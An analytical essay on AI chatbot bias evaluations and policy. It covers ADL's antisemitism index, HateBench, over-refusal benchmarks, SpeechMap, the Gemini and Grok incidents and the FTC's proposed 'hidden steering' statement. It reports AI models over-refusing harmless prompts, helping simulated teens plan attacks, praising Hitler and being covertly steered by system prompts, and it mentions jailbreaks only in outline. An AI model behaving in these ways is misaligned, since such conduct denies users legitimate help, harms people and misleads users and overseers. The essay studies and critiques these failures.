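ADL, which still labels the index "Beta", describes it as a test of how well models "detect and counter" antisemitic and extremist narratives, which is a higher standard than not producing hate. The scores therefore don't mean that 79% of Grok's answers and a fifth of Claude's were antisemitic.

A model asked to summarise the Holocaust-denial article could write fresh arguments for denial, which would be offensive output. It could also summarise the article accurately without comment, refuse without giving a reason, or refuse and explain which claims are false. Kelley wants models to push back as well as reject such requests, so a model that only refused might not get full credit. Two models could therefore get very different scores even if neither wrote a hateful sentence.

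Some of the low-scoring answers were clearly hateful. ADL reports that relatively simple prompts produced a YouTube script whose narrator blamed every major economic collapse on central banks under Jewish control. It also says that Grok's scores of zero reflect answers that "validated rather than countered biased narratives". But an average score doesn't separate such answers from uncritical summaries. *XGUARD*, a test of extremist content by Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), partly avoids this problem by grading answers to 3,840 prompts on five levels of danger, from 0 to 4. A careless summary and a call for violence would get different grades on such a scale.

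ADL's preference for rebuttal over silence is reasonable. FitzGerald and colleagues warn that bluntly shutting down a curious user may do nearly as much damage as endorsing a conspiracy theory. They also cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in particular conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months.

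ADL says its tests reflect how "average users—not bad actors" behave. That may be true of the survey questions, but few ordinary users ask for talking points in defence of Holocaust denial. Those who do might be students preparing a rebuttal or moderators learning to recognise propaganda, who could need an uncritical summary. The index is better evidence of how models handle antisemitic material than of what most users see.

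### The anti-Zionist category

Gizmodo points out that antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different. Blaming Zionists for September 11 is a false conspiracy theory, but opposing a Jewish state is a political position that some Jews hold. Graders who treated such opposition as bias would penalise a model for describing it neutrally. ADL says its category covers antisemitism directed at Zionists, so the dispute is over how ADL distinguished antisemitism from anti-Zionism in individual prompts.

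If the three categories count equally, dropping the disputed anti-Zionist category would still leave Claude well ahead of Grok and Llama. Claude's three scores add up to 240, and at most 100 of those points came from that category, so Claude averaged at least 70 on the other two. Grok's three scores add up to 63, so it averaged at most 31.5 on the other two, assuming it scored zero for anti-Zionist content. By the same calculation, Llama averaged at most 46.5. Dropping the category could still change the order of Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, or put Llama below Grok.

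### Old models and a choice of headline

By December 2026 the tests were more than a year old, and every developer in the index had released newer models. ADL warned in January that the results "capture a moment in time". Its rankings had already changed once. OECD's incident-monitor entry *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025) describes a test that ADL published in March 2025, which found bias in GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Gemini did best of the four, and ADL criticised Claude for significant anti-Israel bias. In the later index, Claude scored 31 points higher than Gemini. The models and the questions had both changed, so it is unclear how much Claude had improved.

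ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested four newer models in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. Researchers asked eight questions about Iran and antisemitism, ten times each in English and Persian. All four models were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Asked in English whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said there was no credible evidence and that the idea echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. One of its Persian answers said only that Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

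Grok's firm English answers do not necessarily show progress since 2025, because these were direct questions, which Grok had already handled well in the index's survey tests. A new round of document summaries and open-ended tasks would be better evidence. ADL did not rank the developers this time.

ADL's press release for the index emphasized Claude, the top scorer. ADL wrote in the subheading that Claude "outperforms peers", gave its score and praised it in two separate passages, but mentioned Grok only in the list of models. Gizmodo instead focused on Grok, calling it the most antisemitic chatbot. ADL presents the index as a roadmap for other companies, so its emphasis is defensible if the aim is to show them what they could achieve. But someone who read only the release would not learn that Grok came last or by how much. Gizmodo also recounts ADL's difficult history with Elon Musk. He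 once accused ADL of trying to kill Twitter, and ADL later defended him over a gesture that looked like a Nazi salute. That history may have made ADL cautious, but nothing in the release shows that it did.

### Whether other tests give the same order

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025. Researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked for help planning violent attacks in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The prompts contained clues such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of misogynist online groups.

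Eight of the ten chatbots helped users plan violent attacks in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently, while Meta AI helped in 97% and the search service Perplexity in 100%. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases.

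Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta therefore finished in the same order as in ADL's index. This is only modest support for ADL's ranking, because three companies would finish in the same order by chance one time in six. The test also measured a different failure from the index, since a model can refuse to help an attacker and still write a racist joke. Grok was not among the ten tested, so the results can't confirm its last place in the index.

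Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent count of actual hate speech in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They repeated an earlier study by giving nine models the same six negative, neutral and positive requests about each of 34 identity groups, such as religions and nationalities. They sent each request three times unaltered and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's safeguards. This produced 1,836 answers per model.

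OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hate speech. A small model from the French company Mistral produced 1,253 hateful answers, or 68% of its total, and OPT, an old Meta model, produced 742, or 40%. Anyone can download GPT-OSS too, so openness alone doesn't explain the gap.

A model with no failures in 1,836 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.16%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from a standard rule, 3 divided by the number of attempts, and applies only to prompts like those tested. The failure rate also depends heavily on whether the tester uses a jailbreak. Across all nine models, 13% of answers to plain requests were hateful, compared with 39% of answers to jailbroken ones.

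GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers, which could raise concerns about bias towards OpenAI. Its grades matched human judgements on about 88% of the 900 answers that people checked, and on all 200 from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. Its most common mistake was labelling harmless text as hate.

Becker and colleagues also found that results can change quickly under the same product name. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079 hateful answers in the original study but only 455 in the repeat, because one of the two jailbreaks no longer worked. GPT-4's count fell from 312 to zero. The researchers did not test Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, so their study can't be used to check most of ADL's ranking.

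### Refusing too much

A model can avoid hateful output by refusing anything that mentions a sensitive subject, but this leads to over-refusal, which means declining harmless or lawful requests. Over-refusal can harm the people the safeguards are meant to protect. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish and loving the Jewish people. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond because the answer might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one set of tests.

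Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 publicly downloadable models refused harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The results below come from OR-Bench, which covers harmful requests in general, not only hate speech.

| Model | Gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata (7B) | 11.7% | 40.7% |
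| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, or practically zero, so a model's refusal rate is almost useless for predicting how safe it is. Alibaba's Qwen did well on both measures, while the Indian model Airavata did badly on both.

Llama looks much safer than DeepSeek in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, the reverse of their order in ADL's index. The two evaluations used different model versions and tasks. On a separate collection of hate speech, DeepSeek's worst result for any group was only 0.59%. Different scoring rules may also contribute to the reversal, because Al Hasan and Biswas count a bare refusal as safe, whereas ADL expects an explanation. The study's unsafe-answer rates are less certain than its refusal rates because its two AI graders often disagreed about what was harmful.

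*SpeechMap update* comes close to reversing ADL's ranking of the big commercial models. SpeechMap is a research project that asks models to write contentious speech and records how often they fully comply. Grok 4.20 fully complied 98.2% of the time with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off, compared with 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 29.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's average across all its models ranked 20th among developers, while xAI had just lost first place to Mistral.

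The grader was itself a Grok model, which SpeechMap had adopted in place of OpenAI's GPT-4o, mainly to save money. Anthropic's average fell from 42.9 to 39.3 after the switch, the largest change SpeechMap lists for any developer. But Anthropic had already ranked 19th under GPT-4o, so bias in Grok's grading can't account for its low position.

A high SpeechMap score is not always good, because fully complying with an offensive request also raises a model's score. A model that writes talking points for a conspiracy theory might gain credit from SpeechMap and lose it with ADL. The two rankings partly reflect a disagreement about what a chatbot should do when a lawful request has an ugly purpose.

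*That Violates My Policies* (2025), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave each of eight models 64 requests, all lawful but controversial. Refusals had fallen since a similar exercise in 2024. Grok 4 answered all 64 requests, but by the same rule of three, its true refusal rate could still be nearly 5%. In the think tank's wider ranking, which also considers company policies and transparency, Grok 4 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 third. Claude Sonnet 4 also led ADL's index, so a model can rebut antisemitism better than its rivals without coming last on free expression.

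Over-refusal can also depend on whom the user wants to criticise. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models for flyers and poems critical of governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek accounted for much of the gap, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyer requests.

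## Arguments about unfair comparison and false equivalence

A critic of xAI can cite ADL's index, in which Grok came last, and a defender can cite SpeechMap, in which xAI ranked near the top. Either way, somebody will object that the comparison is unfair. They may say that it treats two different things as the same, which is a false equivalence, or that it judges two similar things by different standards. Whether the objection is valid depends on the conclusion being drawn, because two incidents can be similar enough to support one claim but not another.

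### How the argument works

Someone who argues from comparison claims that because two cases share a feature, we should draw the same conclusion about both. The objector replies that the cases also differ in a way that matters to the conclusion.

Take the invented companies Aster and Cedar again. Aster's chatbot insults users in one of every million conversations, and Cedar's does so in 50. Suppose somebody says both chatbots insult people, so both companies are equally careless. Pointing out that Cedar's rate is 50 times as high is a good objection, because the rate is evidence of how much care a company takes. The objection would fail if the conclusion were only that both companies owe the insulted users an apology, since a user deserves an apology however rare the insult is.

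Many objectors stop after naming a difference. That is never enough, because any two incidents differ in date, company and wording.

People most often cite differences in intent, direction, severity, frequency, duration, disclosure and correction. Intent affects blame, but readers see the same false statement whether or not anyone planned it. Direction, meaning which political side benefits, is relevant to a claim that chatbots as a whole favour the left, but not to a claim that secret steering is wrong, unless the speaker objects only when opponents do it. Severity and frequency determine the amount of harm. How long a fault lasts and how the company corrects it are evidence of how well the company supervises its product. Disclosure affects whether users could have allowed for a slant.

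### Gemini in 2024 and Grok in 2025

Critics often compare Gemini's racially diverse Nazi soldiers with Grok's failures a year later. The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta did so in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, two days after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. When a user tagged it under a video of a kitten playing in a sink, for example, it replied with a lecture on South Africa. Elon Musk had accused Google of building its politics into Gemini, and now his own chatbot was doing what he had complained about. Gemini had altered pictures even for users who specifically asked for a male pope or white founding fathers.

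DiResta was writing in May 2025, before Grok praised Hitler in July, so the table shows both Grok episodes.

| Difference | Gemini, February 2024 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Google wanted variety in pictures of people, but not false history | Somebody wrote a political instruction, without approval according to xAI | xAI had written the old instructions, but nobody has shown that it wanted the posts |
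| Direction | Towards a cause of the left | Towards a claim popular on the far right | Far right |
| Severity | False pictures that many people found insulting | An unfounded claim of genocide, often with caveats | Praise of Hitler and violent sexual posts about real people |
| Frequency | One known episode of this kind | Second prompt scandal in three months | Third in five months |
| Duration | Three weeks | Hours | 16 hours |
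| Disclosure | Google explained the aim afterwards, but not the method | xAI explained the cause afterwards, but not who was responsible | xAI revealed the old instructions only afterwards |
| Correction | Google switched the feature off and apologised | xAI reversed the edit and promised closer supervision | xAI switched off text replies, apologised and removed the code |

The episodes are similar enough to support DiResta's main conclusion that developers' choices shape what chatbots produce and that users should be able to see those choices. That conclusion doesn't depend on which side benefited or who approved the change. Both companies were also careless. A few obvious test prompts would have exposed Gemini's fault, and a working code review would have stopped the May edit to Grok.

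The Google and xAI incidents don't support the claim that both companies set out to push a political message. Google wanted variety in pictures of ordinary people but also applied it where it made no sense. Someone at xAI gave Grok an instruction about a single current dispute, just as the Trump administration was giving refugee status to white South African farmers. But Google's tuning was company policy, while xAI says the edit to Grok's prompt was unauthorized. The evidence for blaming the company rather than an individual is therefore stronger against Google than against xAI in the May incident, although Google's choice was less partisan.

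Calling Gemini's pictures as offensive as Grok's posts of July 8 would also be a false equivalence. Google's longer duration of three weeks is measured from the launch of the feature rather than from the first complaints, so it shows little about how fast the company reacted. The frequency row counts scandals, and nobody knows what share of either product's output went wrong.

DiResta also contrasts the responses. Google apologised publicly, and Musk posted that a Google executive had phoned him for an hour to promise fixes. When Grok failed, Musk posted daily without acknowledging its strange replies. This is less fair than the rest of the comparison because it compares a company's statement with an owner's silence. The two companies' statements should be compared instead, since xAI also published an explanation, as DiResta mentions. Google said what it had been trying to achieve, while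 xAI said when the edit happened but not who made it or why.

DiResta argues that both companies should take the same three measures: publish every version of their system prompts, keep records that allow outsiders to audit outputs, and disclose when they adjust a model by hand after a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. While DiResta was finishing the post, xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, which she warned might turn out to be "transparency theater". Her doubt proved reasonable two months later, when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that were not among the prompts it had published.

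### The complaint that critics single out xAI

Defenders of xAI have a serious argument that its critics apply a double standard. Most leading models lean left on American issues, and GPT-5.5 argued only for the left in 80% of its answers to The Washington Post. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on a test designed by Anthropic, a competitor, and came first in The Future of Free Speech's ranking.

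Other developers make political choices too. Anthropic decides which questions Claude should treat as settled, Google decided who should appear in its generated images, and reviewers reward some answers over others under guidelines that outsiders can't read. When most of the industry makes similar choices, the result starts to look neutral, and the one company that departs from it looks political. xAI may even suffer for its openness, because a competitor could have trained its model to distrust the media without disclosing it.

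The conservative Media Research Center makes a version of this complaint in a Fox News report on the outlet's own test of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. When asked for the latest major developments about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, all three mentioned his poll numbers or endorsements. None described the crude Reddit posts that Fox News had reported that week, although ChatGPT said his old posts were back at the centre of the campaign. The Media Research Center says Grok credited the Fox story, and praises Grok for showing users its sources. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate.

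This is thin evidence because it consists of one question about one candidate, judged against the outlet's own recent story. A fair test would also ask about a Republican with a comparable scandal. The Media Research Center's other example is that ChatGPT denied in January that anyone had assassinated the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. That denial need not reflect bias, because Kirk died in September 2025 and a model whose training text ended earlier would not know about it unless it searched the web.

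A bigger weakness of the double-standard argument is that it doesn't address intention. The main charge against xAI is that people there changed Grok's answers to suit its owner, and a left lean in OpenAI's models doesn't refute that. The New Republic (2026), a left-leaning magazine, points out that Americans in the 2025 survey rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies. The magazine concludes that the meaning of "neutral" keeps changing to suit whoever complains loudest. The rating also helps xAI's case a little, because a company whose model leans left has a legitimate reason to adjust it. But that doesn't justify telling the model to ignore sources that accuse Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

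No comparable instruction to protect an owner is publicly known at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, though they publish too little for anyone to rule one out. Grok's good test scores are also inconclusive, since a later version scored only 53% on Anthropic's prompts.

Still, xAI's defenders are right that it is inconsistent to count Grok's conservative answers as proof of tampering while treating GPT's liberal ones as an accident. The evidence of deliberate tuning is stronger at xAI because of what Musk and the company wrote, not because of which side Grok's answers favour.

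### When a left-leaning answer is simply correct

Another reply to complaints about left-wing chatbots is that they are only being accurate. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, asked Google's search engine two questions and read its AI summaries. One summary confirmed that climate change is real and mainly due to human activity, and the other said that tax cuts rarely, if ever, fully pay for themselves. Krugman argues that language models usually summarise expert opinion well, and that these answers look left-wing only because Republicans have taken positions that contradict it. Chinasa Okolo of Brookings similarly told the American broadcaster NPR, in remarks quoted in The New Republic, that some people believe that "basic facts with scientific basis are left-leaning, or 'woke.'"

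This argument can hold for factual questions. If a test counts "humans are the main cause of climate change" as a left-only answer, an accurate model will appear to lean left, and it could improve its score only by becoming less accurate.

An answer to a question about values can't be defended as accurate. Whether executions deter murder is a hard factual question, but no deterrence study will settle whether a murderer deserves to die. The Alibaba model that argued for abolishing the death penalty was taking a side on a question that facts can't resolve.

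The electoral college, which elects US presidents through the states rather than by a national vote count, also raises both kinds of question. A chatbot can correctly report that the candidate with fewer votes nationally won in 2000 and 2016. It doesn't follow that the system should be abolished, because its defenders may care more about the role of the states than about the national total. A chatbot that gave only the case for abolition would be slanted even if all its vote counts were right.

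Separating factual questions from questions about values shows how much of a model's political lean can be explained by accuracy. Suppose a test has 40 questions, and on 10 of them the evidence clearly supports the left-leaning answer. A model gets all 10 right. On the other 30, which are about values, it gives 15 left-only answers, 3 right-only answers and 12 that cover both sides.

net lean on all questions = (25 − 3) ÷ 40 = 55 points to the left

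net lean on value questions = (15 − 3) ÷ 30 = 40 points to the left

Accuracy accounts for 15 of the 55 points, which leaves a 40-point lean that the model's defenders can't explain as respect for facts. A test designer could make the same model look better or worse by changing the mix of questions.

Krugman's examples have this problem, because he chose two subjects on which Republican politicians disagree with experts. Questions about the safety of genetically modified food or the effects of rent control might create the opposite impression, since expert opinion on those is often unwelcome on the left. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on plain facts also fit his argument badly, because they leaned left overall but right on the death penalty and taxation.

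Krugman goes further and says there seems to be no way to make an AI "MAGA-friendly without also making it vile and insane". This is wrong about conservative opinions in general. After xAI removed the instructions it blamed for the Nazi posts, Grok still answered many of The New York Times' questions more conservatively than it had in May. Several models also write competent conservative essays on request. His claim is more plausible for a model trained to deny well-established facts, because it may have to treat scientists and news organisations as liars.

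Accurate answers can also be slanted by what they leave out. If Fox News' account is right, each chatbot could have made only true statements about Platner and still given voters an incomplete picture.

### The "woke AI" order and the Missouri letters

The US government has built policy on comparisons of this kind. The executive order of July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). This rule applies to any ideology, but the order also lists as objectionable "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" (quoted in Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). American conservatives associate all of these ideas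 with the left. A model that copied its owner's right-wing opinions would also break the general rule, but the list includes no such example.

Those three groups, which campaign for free expression and digital rights, think the order may be lawful as a rule about government purchases, because a government can generally choose what speech to buy. The order also lets a company comply by disclosing its system prompt. The New Republic is more worried about the order's indirect effect, and cites a warning from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, that a vague standard acts as a constant threat. Companies that can't tell what the order requires may do more than it requires.

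The New Republic also complains that xAI got the cheapest deal in the federal AI purchasing programme a couple of months after Grok praised Hitler. A low price is an ordinary reason to buy something, so the deal is weak evidence of favouritism, though it does show that Grok's posts did not disqualify xAI.

In the same month as the order, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to The New Republic, their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and Bailey suggested that this might be consumer fraud under state law.

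That ranking is poor evidence of fraud. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism mixes facts about what each one said and did with judgments about which of those things matter most, and the request forces the chatbot to put somebody last. Fraud requires a company to mislead its customers, and an unflattering answer about a politician doesn't show that. Bailey would have had a better case if he had found an instruction to mark Trump down, or shown that the chatbots treated Democrats more gently on mirror-image questions. He did not write to xAI or Anthropic, but that would be a double standard only if their chatbots had given the same ranking.

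### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Its chief target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued Colorado over the law in spring 2026, the Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and in May the state replaced the law with a weaker one.

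On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) published its proposed statement after a 2–0 vote. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers, and they rarely check them.
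3. A company that steers its system towards a hidden goal, such as an ideological one, defeats that expectation.
4. Misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to them is deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, whatever the company's motive.

A company couldn't defend itself by saying a state law required the steering. It could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but Arnold & Porter explain that a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. The FTC would not treat ordinary hallucinations (false statements caused by a model's technical limits) as deception. It also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the US Constitution doesn't protect.

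Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the legal theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models tell users. A company could build an openly left-wing chatbot as long as it did not advertise the chatbot as neutral. Moriarty, a former adviser to Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, adds that the same reasoning could apply to hidden advertising or unexpected uses of customers' personal data.

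The statement's examples are much narrower than its theory. They include suppressing accuracy for the sake of "so-called 'equity'" and training a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies could be at risk for training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

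### Whether the FTC passes over xAI

The New Republic accuses the FTC of ignoring xAI, which it says has the best-documented record of hidden steering. The FTC's statement mentions xAI once, in a footnote about how companies advertise, which quotes its description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The statement's only example of a company that might distort facts for ideological reasons cites a news story about Anthropic. Its figure for how rarely people check AI answers also comes from Anthropic, which studied its own users.

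That story, Fox News' *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices* (2026), is about *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a paper that the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell wrote with other researchers. They tested whether models produce less biased output when a prompt asks them to. In one experiment, a model favoured white students over Black students by 3% when it received only the question, but favoured Black students by 7% when the prompt also asked it not to discriminate and to reason before answering. They wrote that such over-correction "may be desirable in certain contexts", such as decisions meant to make up for historical injustices, if local law allows it.

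The two conditions used the same model with different prompts, yet Fox News attributes the difference between them to training. The FTC's use of the story has a larger flaw, because the FTC's example is a company that secretly distorts answers to factual questions, while the experiment tested decisions about students. The paper shows that some Anthropic researchers were open to favouring a disadvantaged group, which is relevant to how they might train a product. But it isn't evidence that Claude misleads anyone about facts, and Anthropic published it openly.

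Grok's February 2025 instruction would have been a much better example, because it protected two people from criticism in a chatbot that xAI advertised as truth-seeking. xAI could reply that an employee added the line without approval and that the company quickly removed it. xAI had published the "politically incorrect" instruction of July 2025 on GitHub, but if a disclosure in the terms of service is too hard to find, a file on a website for programmers probably is too. The same reasoning would apply to the system prompts Anthropic publishes.

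The FTC's omission of xAI doesn't prove favouritism, because a policy statement need not list every offender, and the FTC's theory could apply to xAI later. The choice of exemptions is better evidence of a double standard. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, the lawyer Bilal Sayyed (2026) agrees with the FTC that AI companies must obey deception law and that their motives are irrelevant. But he objects that the FTC's examples of deceptive steering all involve left-wing aims, while it exempts certain safety refusals and security limits without analysing whether they deceive anyone. A user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. Sayyed concludes that both kinds of steering need disclosure or neither does, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other.

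Such evidence may exist, since most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but the FTC would still have to produce it.

Moriarty sees another inconsistency in Ferguson's record. Ferguson dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. He now supports applying the same law to chatbots with hidden ideological aims. Since the referral, three states have accused Snap of advertising the chatbot as safe for children although it gave them advice on hiding alcohol and drugs. Moriarty concedes that there may be a good explanation for the inconsistency, because the FTC's complaint is secret.

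404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the White House's charge of "woke AI" with a long statement denying political bias. In 2026 Anthropic also clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The administration may therefore be hostile to Anthropic for reasons that have little to do with how Claude answers political questions.

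### The legal objections

Some objections concern what consumers expect. Sayyed argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, meaning vague boasts that the law doesn't treat as promises, and that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence before it can find an implied claim in them. If people accept AI answers unchecked over 90% of the time, that shows they rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the companies don't all promise the same thing. xAI advertises "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as safe, accurate and secure.

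Others object that there is no unsteered model to use as a baseline. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by another law firm, ZwillGen, argues that accuracy itself is the result of steering, because a model that has had only its main training just continues text. ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Neither list is wrong, so a regulator couldn't measure how far a company had moved its model from the best answer.

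ZwillGen also disputes the FTC's view that reducing bias lowers accuracy. Early facial recognition systems worked well on white men and worse on other people, and correcting that made them more accurate overall. NCLC, a consumer law group, makes the same objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. It is a good objection for systems whose answers people can check, such as those that match a face to a photograph, but it doesn't hold for Gemini's pictures, where a correction for bias made the output false.

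The main constitutional objection is that the government may not correct the politics of private speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a social media case, the Supreme Court wrote that governments have no business deciding "the right balance of private expression". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, apply this to chatbots and cite an FTC precedent from 2004, when the agency's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so without evaluating the news. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask how people would react if the FTC told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent warning about their ideology. They warn that a future commission could use the same power over what chatbots tell users about climate science or vaccines.

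The strength of the newspaper comparison depends on whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech. Szóka and colleagues say they are, but Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court has not decided this and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett has called attention to the question. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, rather than editorial judgment.

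The central disagreement is whether the FTC can police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. Moriarty thinks it can, by comparing a company's advertising with what the company did, while Szóka and colleagues say it can't. Each is right about some cases. An investigator can find that xAI told Grok to ignore certain sources by reading a prompt, without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation. But the investigator would have to take a political position to find that a chatbot's essay on immigration is worse than the best possible essay. Sayyed's proposed revision follows this distinction by limiting the theory to verifiable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources its maker named or followed a stated rule.

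Few of these lawyers support the attempt to override state law. Nearly all of them point out that a company could obey Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which would deceive nobody and avoid any conflict between the two laws. A policy statement is also not binding. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's claim that a state law requiring deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That may be true, but Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF respond that the FTC has not identified any such law.

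Some of these critics are open to disclosure. The three groups suggest that a law could require companies to publish their system prompts, because the text already exists and a company would not have to describe its own values as ideological. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about such prompts. Grok's July 2025 failure shows that this remedy works only if the published text matches what the product is running.

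The FTC does not appear to have finalized its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by early December 2026. It stopped taking comments on July 31, and in late August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date.

### Questions to ask about any comparison

- What is the conclusion? "Both companies should publish their prompts" needs much less similarity between two cases than "both companies are equally to blame".
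- If someone says the cases differ, would the conclusion change if that difference disappeared?
- Would the speaker say the same if the companies, or the political parties, changed places? Someone who excuses an unpublished instruction at one developer has to excuse it at another.
- Is the evidence about the same thing as the charge, whether that is lean, intention or offensive output?
- Is the disputed answer about a fact, a value or both? If it is about a fact, is it correct, and did the chatbot leave out anything important?
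- Do the examples all come from one side and the exceptions all from the other?
- Does the comparison match like with like? An official apology belongs beside another company's official statement, and a test of this year's model beside a test of a competitor's current one.
- How did each case become known, and would a similar case at the other company have come to light?
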